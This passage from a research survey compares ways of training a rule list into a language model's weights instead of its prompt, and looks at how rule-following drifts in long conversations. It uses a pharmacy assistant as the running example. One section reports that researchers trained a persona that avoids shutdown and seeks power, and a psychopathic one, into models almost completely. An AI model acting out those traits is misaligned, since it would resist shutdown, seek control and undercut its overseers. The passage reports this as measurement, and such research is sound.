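where *y⁺* is the preferred answer, *y⁻* is the rejected one, *p* is the model in training and *p₀* is the model as it was before. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that developers choose. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss then falls to 0.49, so the model still has a good reason to keep moving.

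Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, produced the pairs from a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personalities, including humorous, loving and malicious ones. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and wrote the preferred answers. The smaller model being trained wrote the rejected answers to the same questions without seeing the statements. Some questions came from an existing collection. The researchers wrote a few more for each statement and had another model expand the list, which greatly reduced the amount of data they needed.

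Pairs like these show the model what to stop doing as well as what to do, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. But the two answers come from different models, so they can differ in length, vocabulary and general competence as well as in personality. DPO trains on all of these differences, including ones the developers don't care about. The pharmacy could reduce the problem by having one model write both answers, one with line 17 and one without it, although the rejected answer will then sometimes follow the rule too.

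Maiya and colleagues added a second stage. The newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a long encyclopedia article about itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. They fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts so that it would pick up details that the constitution left out. The trained personality held up better under hostile prompting than one set by a system prompt. The method suits a safety rule less well than a personality, because a pharmacist who approved line 17 hasn't approved the details the model adds to it.

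### Giving the teacher only the rules that apply

A teacher with 40 rules in its prompt has the same trouble with long lists as any other prompted model, and its mistakes go into the training data. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) avoids this by giving the teacher only the rules that each question needs. The method also writes its own questions from the text of the rules and three example questions.

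A model first splits the text into separate rules. For each new question, a *base model*, which has been trained only to continue text, picks a few rules that could plausibly come up together, such as those on children's doses and on allergies. An ordinary assistant model then writes a question that involves them, perhaps from a father whose son has a fever and reacts badly to ibuprofen. Asawa and colleagues used a base model to pick the rules because assistant models chose almost the same few every time.

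The assistant model then checks every rule in the list to decide whether the new question needs it. This adds rules that the question made relevant by accident, perhaps because the father also mentions another medicine, and drops any that turned out not to matter. Finally, the teacher answers the question with only the remaining rules in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities with no rules in its prompt. The loss is forward KL, as in Snell's method, over the teacher's 100 most likely tokens.

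The researchers built a test with 30 shop discount rules to measure how much the filtering helped. With the same 8,000 generated questions, the model trained on filtered rules reached 36%, while one whose teacher always had all 30 rules reached 30%. Checking the rules takes the most computation. For the pharmacy's 40 rules and 8,000 questions, the model would make 320,000 yes-or-no decisions, but only once, before training. For very long texts, Asawa and colleagues had the model check rules in batches.

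The method also depends on the teacher being able to follow the rules when they are in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B answered under 5% of the discount questions correctly with every rule in its prompt, and training didn't help. Every generated question also starts from some of the rules, so the data is unlikely to include ordinary questions, such as whether the shop opens on Sunday. The trained assistant could then start applying rules to questions they don't cover. The pharmacy could mix in ordinary questions to prevent this, as Yang and colleagues mixed harmless requests into their safety task.

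### Training the model to state the rule

The methods described so far aim to make a model behave as if it had read the rule, without necessarily mentioning it. Other methods train the model to write out the rule as part of its answer. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) have a model find its own principles and then learn to use them. Their algorithm, STaPLe, starts from a large collection of questions with good reference answers.

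1. The model answers a question. If its answer is already close to the reference, no principle is needed and the algorithm moves on.
2. Otherwise the model looks at the reference answer as a hint and proposes several principles that would improve its own attempt, such as "directness".
3. For each principle, the model revises its first answer without seeing the reference.
4. The program keeps the revision closest to the reference, along with its principle. If none is closer than the first answer was, it discards the question.
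5. The researchers fine-tune the model to produce the principle and then the revision, given the question and the first answer.

The whole process then repeats with the improved model and new questions. Hiding the reference in step 3 keeps the model from copying it, although a principle could still reveal part of the answer. The program measures closeness with ROUGE-L, a score based on the words that two texts share in the same order. This measure is crude because it would give a low score to questions that mean the same thing in different words, such as "What does your daughter weigh?" and "Could you tell me how heavy she is?"

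The process produces thousands of principles, too many for anyone to read. In one version, the program groups similar principles and replaces each with the most central one in its group. This shortened the list by about half or more over four rounds, and the models trained with it did about as well.

Training a model to state the principle seems to help a little. On AlpacaEval, which has a judge model compare answers to everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 26.9% before training. Training on the best revisions alone raised it to 31.8%, and training on the principles as well raised it to 33.4%. Including the principles improved the two other models by 2.4 and 2.8 points. These are small differences on tests of general helpfulness, and the principles concern qualities like directness. The results don't show whether a model that states a specific rule, such as "ask for the child's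 weight", is more likely to follow it.

Deliberative alignment applies a similar idea to rules that people wrote. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training the company's o-series models on the text of its safety policies, so that they reason about the relevant passages before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a stronger model teaches a weaker one with this method. Each training prompt is labelled with a safety category. The stronger model receives the prompt and the policies for that category, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The weaker model is then trained to produce that reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. According to BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, a judge model scores new answers against the policies in a further stage, and those scores become the reward for reinforcement learning.

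Although this puts the words of the rule into the weights, it differs from the counting example because the model trains on reasoning in which a particular request brings up the policy and the policy leads to a particular answer. The model never trains on the policy as a document. In the pharmacy's version, the assistant would get a question about cough syrup, note in its reasoning that the customer hasn't given the child's weight, recall that it must ask, and do so. This kind of training may not need much data. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues built a set of this kind with only 1,000 examples.

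### What each method needs

| Method | Starting material | Check on the training data | Extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterAlign (Chen and colleagues) | 200 to 38,961 hostile prompts | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-4, to write the rules |
| Context distillation (Snell and colleagues) | The rules and sample questions, which a model can write | None | None |
| On-policy context distillation (Ye and colleagues) | The rules and a set of questions | None | A larger teacher is optional |
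| Preference pairs (Maiya and colleagues) | About ten written statements and a set of questions | None | A larger teacher |
| SIEVE (Asawa and colleagues) | The rules and three example questions | A model decides which rules apply | A base model |
| STaPLe (Ramji and colleagues) | 50,000 questions with reference answers, then 10,000 a round | Word overlap with the reference | None |
| Deliberative alignment (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*) | Written policies and prompts sorted by category | A judge model, in the reinforcement learning stage | A stronger reasoning model |

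Revision, preference pairs and deliberative alignment need only the teacher's text, so a company can use a commercial model as the teacher through an API. The KL-based methods need the teacher's probabilities, which are easy to get when the teacher is a copy of the company's own model and often impossible to get otherwise.

It's hard to compare how much computing different studies used. Asawa and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and got worse results with LoRA adapters. Dhoot's and Maiya's groups used adapters throughout. On-policy methods have the student write new answers at every step, which makes each step slower, but they can still need much less computing overall than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, which used 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to reach 67.6% on a mathematics competition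 test, and 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation to reach 74.4%.

The pharmacy has 40 rules, 2,000 old conversations and no collection of approved answers, so it can't use STaPLe unless its pharmacists write thousands of replies. It could start with revision or context distillation straight away, if it runs a model whose weights it can change. It would be more useful for the pharmacists to check a few hundred of the teacher's answers before training begins, because none of the KL-based methods would detect on its own that the teacher had misread line 17.

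## Does the trained model follow the rules as well as the prompted one?

Once the pharmacy chain has trained its assistant, it can compare it with the version that reads the rule list. Suppose the chain writes 100 new messages from parents asking for a dose, and counts the replies that ask for the child's weight before naming a number. The original assistant does this in 20 replies, the assistant with the list in its prompt in 80, and the trained assistant, without the list, in 65. Training therefore added 45 good replies, compared with 60 for the prompt.

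### Consolidation and retention

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, call this share the *consolidation rate*:

*CR* = (*T* − *B*) / (*P* − *B*)

Here *B* is the original model's score without the text, *P* is its score with the text in the prompt, and *T* is the trained model's score without the text. For the pharmacy, the rate is 45/60, or 0.75. A rate of 1 means training recovered the whole gain from the prompt, and a negative rate means the model got worse at the task it was trained on.

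An assistant that asked every customer for a child's weight, including those who want the opening hours, would have an excellent consolidation rate. The *retention rate* catches this problem. It divides the trained model's score by the original model's score on things the rule shouldn't affect:

*RR* = *T′* / *B′*

If the original assistant answers 90 of 100 questions about opening hours and loyalty cards correctly and the trained one answers 87, the retention rate is 87/90, or about 0.97.

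The consolidation rate is unreliable when the text barely helps in the prompt, because *P* − *B* is then close to zero and a chance difference of a few answers can change the rate drastically. The rate is also relative to the prompted model's performance. If the prompted model obeys a rule 30% of the time, a trained model can do better and still break the rule in most of its replies.

### Beating the prompt

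Rates above 1 are common. Ye and colleagues, whose on-policy method trains a model on its own answers, gave Llama 3.1 8B a system prompt telling it to weigh the options carefully and explain its choice. On 500 multiple-choice medical questions, the model scored 68.4% without the prompt and 72.2% with it. After training, it scored 76.7% without the prompt:

*CR* = (76.7 − 68.4) / (72.2 − 68.4) = 8.3 / 3.8 ≈ 2.2

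Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the trained model practised on up to 6,400 medical questions that the prompted model never saw. The teacher was the same model with the prompt, and its signal didn't depend on the correct answers, so the trained model can't have learned new medicine from an answer key. It may have become more consistent at using what it already knew. A fairer comparison would also use those questions to improve the prompt.

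The choice of which version to report also raised the score. The researchers saved the model every two steps, which gave 25 versions, and reported the average of the three that scored best on the test itself. With 500 questions, chance alone moves a score in the seventies by about two points. If all 25 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best three would average about three points above their true level. The real inflation is probably smaller, because successive versions make many of the same mistakes. Subtracting the full three points would still leave the rate at about 1.4.

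The table gives the results for all nine combinations of task and model that Ye and colleagues report with a same-size teacher. The last column applies the formula above to their scores.

| Task and model | No text | Text in prompt | Older distillation | On-policy | On-policy *CR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 1.5 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 1.3 |
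| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 1.1 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 2.2 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 2.4 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 2.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 1.9 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 1.4 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 2.5 |

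The trained model and the older off-policy method both beat the prompted model in every row. But the highest rates come from rows where the prompt added little. In the three rows where it added 25 points or more, the rate is between 1.1 and 1.4. On Sokoban, the trained model solved 69 of 128 boards and the prompted one solved 62. That lead is modest, particularly since here too the researchers picked the version with the best test score.

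The safety rows come from the test on tweets and hateful posts. Llama 3.2 3B's 30.7% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and part of the prompt's large benefit may have come from fixing that. The prompt also contains five numbered guidelines, such as separating opinion from fact and looking at several sides of an argument, which makes it the closest thing in the study to the pharmacy's rule list. But the test checks only the final yes or no, so a trained model could ignore four of the five guidelines and still get the same score.

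### The lessons behind the scores

For mathematics and the games, the model wrote the text itself. It worked through 30 problems and added lessons from each one to a list. Ye and colleagues repeated this ten times and kept a copy of the list after each problem, which gave them 300 lists. One mathematics lesson is that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Another is to fix one position in a circular arrangement before counting the rest.

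The lessons for Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a small grid without falling into holes, were less reliable. One used the word "walls" for the holes, and another included the nonsensical advice of "moving right to expand the grid". Lists like these still raised the score a great deal. The researchers had removed some rules from the game descriptions, so even a flawed lesson could supply information the model lacked.

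The choice of list mattered as much as where the list was kept. The scores in the table come from the best of the 300 lists, which the researchers picked by testing each one on a separate set of problems. They also tried three lists chosen at random. Qwen3-1.7B won 20.2% of Frozen Lake games with a random list in its prompt, compared with 31.4% with the best list. Training on the random lists raised the 20.2% to 26.5%, with a wide spread among the three. So on this game, choosing a better list gained about 11 points, and moving a random one into the weights gained about 6. On mathematics, both gains were between one and about two points.

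Past attempts helped Qwen3-8B only after they were turned into lessons. It solved 75.1% of a set of mathematics problems with nothing extra in its prompt, 70.5% with its raw past attempts, and 77.4% with lessons drawn from such attempts. A long worked solution to a different problem is mostly a distraction, which suggests that the pharmacy shouldn't paste last month's bad conversations into the prompt without first drawing lessons from them.

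Lessons didn't always transfer between models, however. Ye and colleagues put lessons written by Qwen3-8B straight into the prompts of the 4B and 1.7B versions, which could lower the smaller models' scores. Training the smaller models with the 8B model as a teacher that read the lessons improved them at every size. This comparison is tilted toward training, because a small model that learns from a larger one also picks up some of its general ability. The pharmacy still has a reason to test rules on the assistant that will read them, especially if a much stronger model wrote them.

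The trained models lost little of their other abilities. Ye and colleagues tested them on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys simple instructions about the form of its answer. With the best lists, retention rates were about 0.99 on all three tasks. The older method did slightly worse, at 0.97 for Frozen Lake. In another test, a 3B model that learned the safety prompt from a 7B teacher with the on-policy method kept its original score on the medical questions, about four points above the older method.

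### Discounts and basketball trades

The 30 shop discounts that Asawa and colleagues used to test SIEVE are closer to a company rulebook than the medical prompt, which told the model how to behave in general. For example, one discount takes 20% off food for senior citizens, and another takes 20% off the whole purchase if the customer has a certain promo code and spends at least $100. Each test question describes a customer and a shopping cart and explains the order in which to apply discounts, but a trained model has to know the discounts themselves. The test had 256 carts, and an answer counted only if the final price was right to the cent.

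SIEVE's 36% came from training on 8,000 generated questions with one teacher answer each. When trained on about 1,000 distinct questions with eight different answers each, Qwen3-8B priced 38% of the carts correctly with no rules in its prompt. Asawa and colleagues report that this is a 37.7% relative improvement over the same model with all 30 rules in its prompt, which implies that the prompted model priced about a quarter of the carts correctly.

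The trained model had an advantage here because its teacher saw only the relevant rules, perhaps three or four, while the prompted model had to find them among 30. A better comparison would also give the prompted model only the relevant rules, as a skill file allows, but the main comparisons leave that out. A further test of the filtering compared SIEVE with the ordinary method, whose teacher read all 30 rules. The ordinary method scored 27% after training on questions from the same program that wrote the test. SIEVE scored 34% with the same number of questions, even though a model had made up its questions.

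Training helped weaker models less. Rnj-1, another model of about the same size, scored 14.0% with the rules in its prompt and 17.0% after training, but that difference is only about eight carts and could easily be chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.5% with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training. The consolidation rate hides this case, because it can be high even when the prompt barely helped. Even the best result in the study leaves 62% of customers with the wrong price, and a shop would do much better to have the model call a few lines of ordinary code.

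Asawa and colleagues also tried the National Basketball Association's rules on player trades, which run to about 20,000 tokens. The model has to decide whether a series of trades is legal and, if not, name the violation. After training on 16,000 generated questions, the model roughly matched the one with the rules in its prompt. It did about 10% better, in relative terms, than a model whose teacher read the full rules every time. Training worked less well on a much longer text, a 50,000-token grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. Qwen3-8B's translation score, which measures overlap with correct translations, rose from 15.9 to 24.5, which the researchers describe as still short of the model that had the book in its prompt.

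### Skills for programming agents

A skill may not be worth training into the weights if putting it in the prompt doesn't help the agent or makes it perform worse. Han and colleagues found that most public programming skills make no measurable difference. In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 21 skills from Han and colleagues' benchmark, including all seven that had helped in the original study. To create the training data, a model read each skill file, wrote requests that would call for the skill, and answered them in up to 700 words describing the steps to take. Each adapter was trained on these requests and answers without the skill file. The agent then loaded the matching adapter for each task.

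The agent, running on Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 210 programming tasks in each condition:

| | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 59 of 210 | 28.1% |
| Skill text in the prompt | 54 of 210 | 25.7% |
| Skill adapter | 65 of 210 | 31.0% |

The consolidation rate is meaningless here because the text made the agent slightly worse. The denominator is −5 tasks, so the formula gives (65 − 59)/(54 − 59) = −1.2, even though the adapter did better than either alternative.

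Gaps this small aren't reliable. The largest, between the adapter and the skill text, is 11 tasks, or 5.2 percentage points. If the tasks in the two conditions behaved like independent draws, the uncertainty on that gap would run from about −3 to +14 points. The results for individual skills are also inconclusive. The adapter passed more tasks than the text on 8 skills, fewer on 3 and the same number on 10, and a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. The adapter's 6-task lead over no skill is even weaker evidence. Zhang and Qi don't report repeated runs or a significance test, and programming agents' results vary a lot between runs.

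They do report some checks on whether the adapters had learned particular skills. On six skills, a single adapter trained on examples for many skills did worse than separate adapters for each skill. On one of the six, automated software builds, it passed 3 of 10 tasks, compared with 7 for the dedicated adapter. In another test, they loaded the wrong adapter. With the adapter for the least similar skill, the pass rate fell from 46.7% to 35.6%, which was still above the rate with no skill. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general effect, such as a habit of working in orderly steps.

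The token savings are easier to believe, because the agent with an adapter didn't have the skill text in its prompt. It used 6.6% fewer tokens per step than the agent with the text. Zhang and Qi expect an adapter to capture a skill's main behaviour but lose rare cases. That matters for a rule list, because the rare cases, such as a child with kidney disease, may be the ones the pharmacists care about most.

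### One method across five kinds of task

Cortex is the broadest comparison so far. For most tasks, the original model reads a text, makes up questions about situations where the text would be useful, and answers them with the text in its prompt. A copy of the model then trains on these examples without the text, using a loss much like the one in Yang and colleagues' rule distillation. The training set also includes a few general questions with the original model's normal answers, to limit other changes in the copy's behavior.

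Cortex trains only in the feed-forward parts of a language model because earlier research linked them to stored facts. In each layer, the feed-forward part processes each token separately after the attention part has brought in information from other tokens. The Synaptic version of Cortex adds small LoRA-style tables to the existing feed-forward tables. The Structural version leaves those tables as they are and adds new units beside them. An operator can merge either kind of change into the model's ordinary weights.

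Zhang and colleagues tested both on five kinds of text:

- Summaries of what an agent learned from earlier attempts at household tasks or customer service.
- Documentation for 15 Python packages released between November 2025 and February 2026.
- Instructions to adopt a power-seeking or psychopathic personality.
- Instructions to refuse questions about ten famous people, which bear mainly on how to withdraw a rule.
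- Fifty changed facts.

They wrote the texts by hand and adapted them to each model where necessary, so that every text would help noticeably when it was in the prompt. This makes the consolidation rate easier to interpret, but the results give little information about ordinary texts that don't help. The table shows a selection of the results, with all 15 packages or all 50 facts trained in together. The two persona rows use different scales, a rating from 1 to 4 for power-seeking and a percentage for psychopathy.

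| Text and model | No text | Text in prompt | *CR*, Structural | *CR*, Synaptic | *RR*, Structural | *RR*, Synaptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 facts, Qwen2.5-14B | 9.3 | 88.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 15 packages, Qwen2.5-14B | 25.3 | 68.9 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 15 packages, GPT-OSS-20B | 34.3 | 79.2 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Household tasks, Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 84.6 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
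| Household tasks, GPT-OSS-20B | 5.2 | 92.5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Customer service, GPT-OSS-20B | 60.3 | 64.7 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Power-seeking, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Psychopathy, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 | 99.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | n/a | n/a |

Apart from the household tasks, the trained model usually fell short of the prompted one. The clearest example is the package documentation. Putting it in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-14B from 25.3% to 68.9% on programming problems, while the better version of Cortex reached 57.4% without it. Zhang and colleagues also ran Ye and colleagues' on-policy method on this task, and it recovered only 0.41 of the gain, compared with more than 1 in its original tests. One likely reason is the weakness of reverse KL described earlier. A model that has never seen a package will rarely write its function names, so training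 on its own answers gives it few chances to learn them.

Training many texts into the weights at once was harder for some models. GPT-OSS-20B recovered more than 0.9 of the gain when each package had its own adapter, but about half when a single update covered all 15. The larger GPT-OSS-120B lost much less, going from 0.82–0.85 to 0.73–0.80. A method that works for the pharmacy's line 17 alone may not work for all 40 lines.

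The gap is different for facts. For each changed fact, the test includes a direct question, a rephrased version, and a question that requires reasoning from the fact. With all 50 facts in its prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 100% of the direct questions and 62% of the reasoning questions. The Synaptic version answered 93% and 36%, respectively. Measured from the original model's scores, training recovered 0.93 of the prompt's gain on direct questions but only about 0.42 on reasoning questions. Larger models did better, but a trained assistant could plausibly recite line 17 and still not recognize that it applies to an antihistamine.

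For simple facts, an ordinary LoRA adapter worked about as well as Cortex. Trained on the same questions and answers with no KL term, it recovered 0.92 of the gain on Qwen2.5-14B. The source of the answers mattered more. On GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers kept the same questions but replaced the model's own answers with ones from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model. Accuracy on the new facts fell from 89.5% to 21.4%, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 75.8% to 15.9%. This is one model and one task, but it is a reason for caution if a company plans to buy its training answers from a better model.

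### When the agent gets better and everything else gets worse

In the household tasks, an agent moves through a simulated home and carries out orders such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen2.5-14B completed 93.0% of these tasks with the rules trained into its weights and 84.6% with the rules in its prompt. Extra practice probably explains some of this difference, as it did in the medical test. The researchers also kept only successful attempts as training examples, which gave the trained model information about what worked beyond what was in the written summary.

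Even as a prompt, the summary lowered Qwen2.5-14B's scores on tests unrelated to the rules. Its general knowledge score dropped from 81.7% to 68.9%, and its mathematics score from 94.5% to 86.5%. Training had a similar effect, and averaged over the unrelated tests, the prompted model kept 86% of its original performance and the trained models kept 88%. So the prompted model isn't automatically safer for customers whose questions have nothing to do with the rules, although an operator that can recognise those questions can leave the summary out of the prompt.

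The worst result was on GPT-OSS-20B. The Synaptic version completed 93.0% of household tasks, slightly more than the prompted model, but its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 36.1% and its competition mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 0%. Testing only the new skill would have missed these losses. The Structural version, which added new units and left the old tables unchanged, lost very little.

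The customer service test, τ²-Bench, most resembles the pharmacy's situation. An agent handles simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and has to follow each company's policy. The policy stays in the prompt throughout, and only a summary of lessons from earlier conversations is trained into the weights. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 181 of 300 attempts without the summary and in 194 with it. After training, the Structural version succeeded in 186 and the Synaptic version in 169, which is fewer than the untrained model managed without the summary.

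Those counts give consolidation rates of 5/13 and −12/13, but the rates are much less precise than they look. The summary's whole benefit was 13 more successes in 300 attempts, about the size of difference that chance would produce. With the summary, the agent solved 83 of the 100 tasks at least once in three tries, slightly fewer than the 85 it solved without it. The summary may not have helped much, and neither kind of training clearly improved on it.

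### Skills and facts, and a little about values

Most of these results concern a model's knowledge or skills. Mathematics, games, medical exam questions, discounts, trade rules, software and household tasks all have a correct outcome that a program can check. Ye and colleagues' safety test also measures knowledge or skill, since the model judges other people's posts.

The two personality tests are the main exception. For power-seeking, a system prompt of about 350 tokens instructed the model to avoid shutdown and always pick the option that gave it more control, and another model rated its answers to 200 open questions. For psychopathy, the prompt described a ruthless egoist, and the test was 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both traits moved into the weights very well. On Gemma 3 12B, both versions of Cortex recovered essentially all of the gain on each trait, while earlier methods for steering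 a model's personality recovered at most 0.24 of it. The one clear failure was the Synaptic version on Qwen3-4B, which recovered 0.48 of the psychopathy gain, compared with 0.98 for the Structural version.

These traits are probably easier to train in than a rule like line 17. The same attitude fits almost every question, so there is no need to work out whether the instruction applies. The questions are also only about what the model would choose, and don't require it to carry out a task. The researchers' only check for side effects was whether the power-seeking answers were fluent, and they report no retention score for psychopathy. The tests therefore don't show whether training a model to favor its own power also made it less honest with users or worse at arithmetic.

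Dhoot and colleagues' study of caution with money, described earlier, is the other direct comparison that concerns a model's own dispositions. None of these studies compared how often prompted and trained models follow a safety rule, such as line 17, that a model wrote after its own failure. The pharmacy would have to run that test itself, and it would need more than 100 parents. It would need about 900 test conversations with each assistant to have a good chance of telling one that asks for the child's weight 80% of the time from one that asks 85% of the time.

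## Does the behaviour last through long conversations, new tasks and pressure from users?

Many of the tests so far scored a single answer to a single question. A father who contacts the pharmacy may spend twenty messages on a lost prescription and a sunburn before he mentions that his son has a fever. When the assistant asks for the boy's weight, he may tell it to stop stalling. The chain may also use the same model in places where nobody was thinking of line 17. In all the tests below, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so the tests don't measure whether later training can undo a rule.

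### Long conversations

*Instruction drift* is the weakening of an instruction's effect as a conversation grows longer. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured it by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to reply in French and the other to be full of joy. To check the French speaker at round five, the researchers replaced the message it received in that round with a standard question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated how likely the reply was to be French. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, although it had seen only that copy's messages and not its system prompt.

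The proposed cause is attention. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token affects the next one, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is therefore

π(*t*) = Σᵢ α(*t*, *i*)

where α(*t*, *i*) is the weight on token *i* when the text is *t* tokens long, and the sum runs over the tokens of the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a rule list of 800 tokens would get 80% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 10% in a text of 8,000. Real attention isn't even. In one part of a small LLaMA model, Li and colleagues found that the share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

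They call this a hypothesis because they observed only that attention and obedience decline together. They also amplified the model's attention to the system prompt while it ran, which kept it closer to its instructions, with less harm to its other abilities than two alternative methods caused. This is better evidence for the hypothesis, because changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour.

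A second cause is that models copy their own earlier replies. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested four open models on conversations of up to 50 turns with one standing instruction, such as answering in bullet points. They supplied the assistant's earlier replies themselves, making all of them either obey or break the instruction. The models mostly continued whichever pattern they were given. With the two smaller models, obedient replies had this effect even when the conversation never stated the instruction.

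A single disobedient reply can weaken a model's obedience later in the conversation. In one experiment, every earlier reply followed the instruction except one, five turns before the test question. Gemma2 27B then followed the instruction 73.9% of the time in 10-turn conversations, 33.6% at 25 turns and 31.8% at 50. The smaller Gemma 7B stayed between 55% and 58% throughout. *IHDec* (2026) also suggests that earlier replies affect obedience. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's formatting request, replacing the assistant's earlier replies with neutral text improved its obedience to the system prompt. If the pharmacy's assistant has already named one dose without asking, that reply is part of the text it's continuing.

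These were older models, and newer ones do better in short conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a standing rule and then asking follow-up questions that made it awkward to keep. For example, a user who had asked for exactly three bullet points would then ask for the pros and cons of several approaches. On average, the models satisfied both the rule and the question 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4% and fell ten points between those turns, while the other six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 96%.

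Twelve turns isn't very long, though. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 50-turn conversations, using rules that real users had given to chatbots. When users stated a single rule once, in the first turn, accuracy fell by an average of 26% by the last turn. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when users added the rules one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier settings and 40% in the hardest. When a user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then declined faster than before.

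Models that drift can usually still state the rule. At each test point, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the rule. It could do so in 88.6% of the failures. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives an example close to the pharmacy's business. Grok 4.5 remembered that a user had a cat and knew that lilies are toxic to cats, yet it recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. So the chain can't check for drift by asking the assistant whether it remembers line 17.

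### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift reaches a limit. At each turn they computed *D*, the KL divergence between a small open model's probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. Over about ten turns *D* moved around within a band and didn't climb. They then fitted a line to its changes:

*D*(next turn) − *D*(this turn) = *a* + *b* × *D*(this turn)

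If *b* is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and *D* should settle at −*a*/*b*, where the change is zero. For LLaMA 3.1 8B this level was 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with reminders at turns 4 and 7.

The fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks. Random error that makes *D* too high at one turn makes it appear to fall at the next, which pushes *b* below zero even if nothing is pulling the model back. A stable level can also be a bad one. Gemma2 27B's results at 25 and 50 turns are nearly the same, but it followed the style instructions only 9% of the time at 25 turns and 2% at 50, so the rate could hardly fall further.

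Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found no levelling off in 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with attention difficulties who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms came through on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any help, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Leins and colleagues suggest the kind of conversation may explain the difference. In Dongre and colleagues' tests, which included simulated shopping and flight bookings, the other party's requests may keep bringing the goal back up, whereas the friend never mentioned the student's condition. The pharmacy's case is somewhere between the two, and a question about a dose is itself a cue for line 17, even at message thirty.

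Whether a rule forbids or requires something may matter too. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that in three of four models, compliance with prohibitions fell as conversations grew longer, while compliance with requirements held. Mistral Large 3, for example, followed "never use bullet points" 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Robinette and colleagues' results look like the reverse. In Gemma2 27B, compliance with style requirements fell sharply, while compliance with security and alignment rules, mostly bans on particular words, fell only from 65% to 58%.

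The two findings are consistent if the rules that fade are the ones that go against a model's habits. Models often use bullet points, so a rule against them goes against habit, but most answers wouldn't include the word "bomb" even without a rule. If that's right, line 17 is at some risk of fading, because its requirement to ask a question implicitly bans the assistant from naming a dose straight away, which it does readily.

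### What reminders achieve

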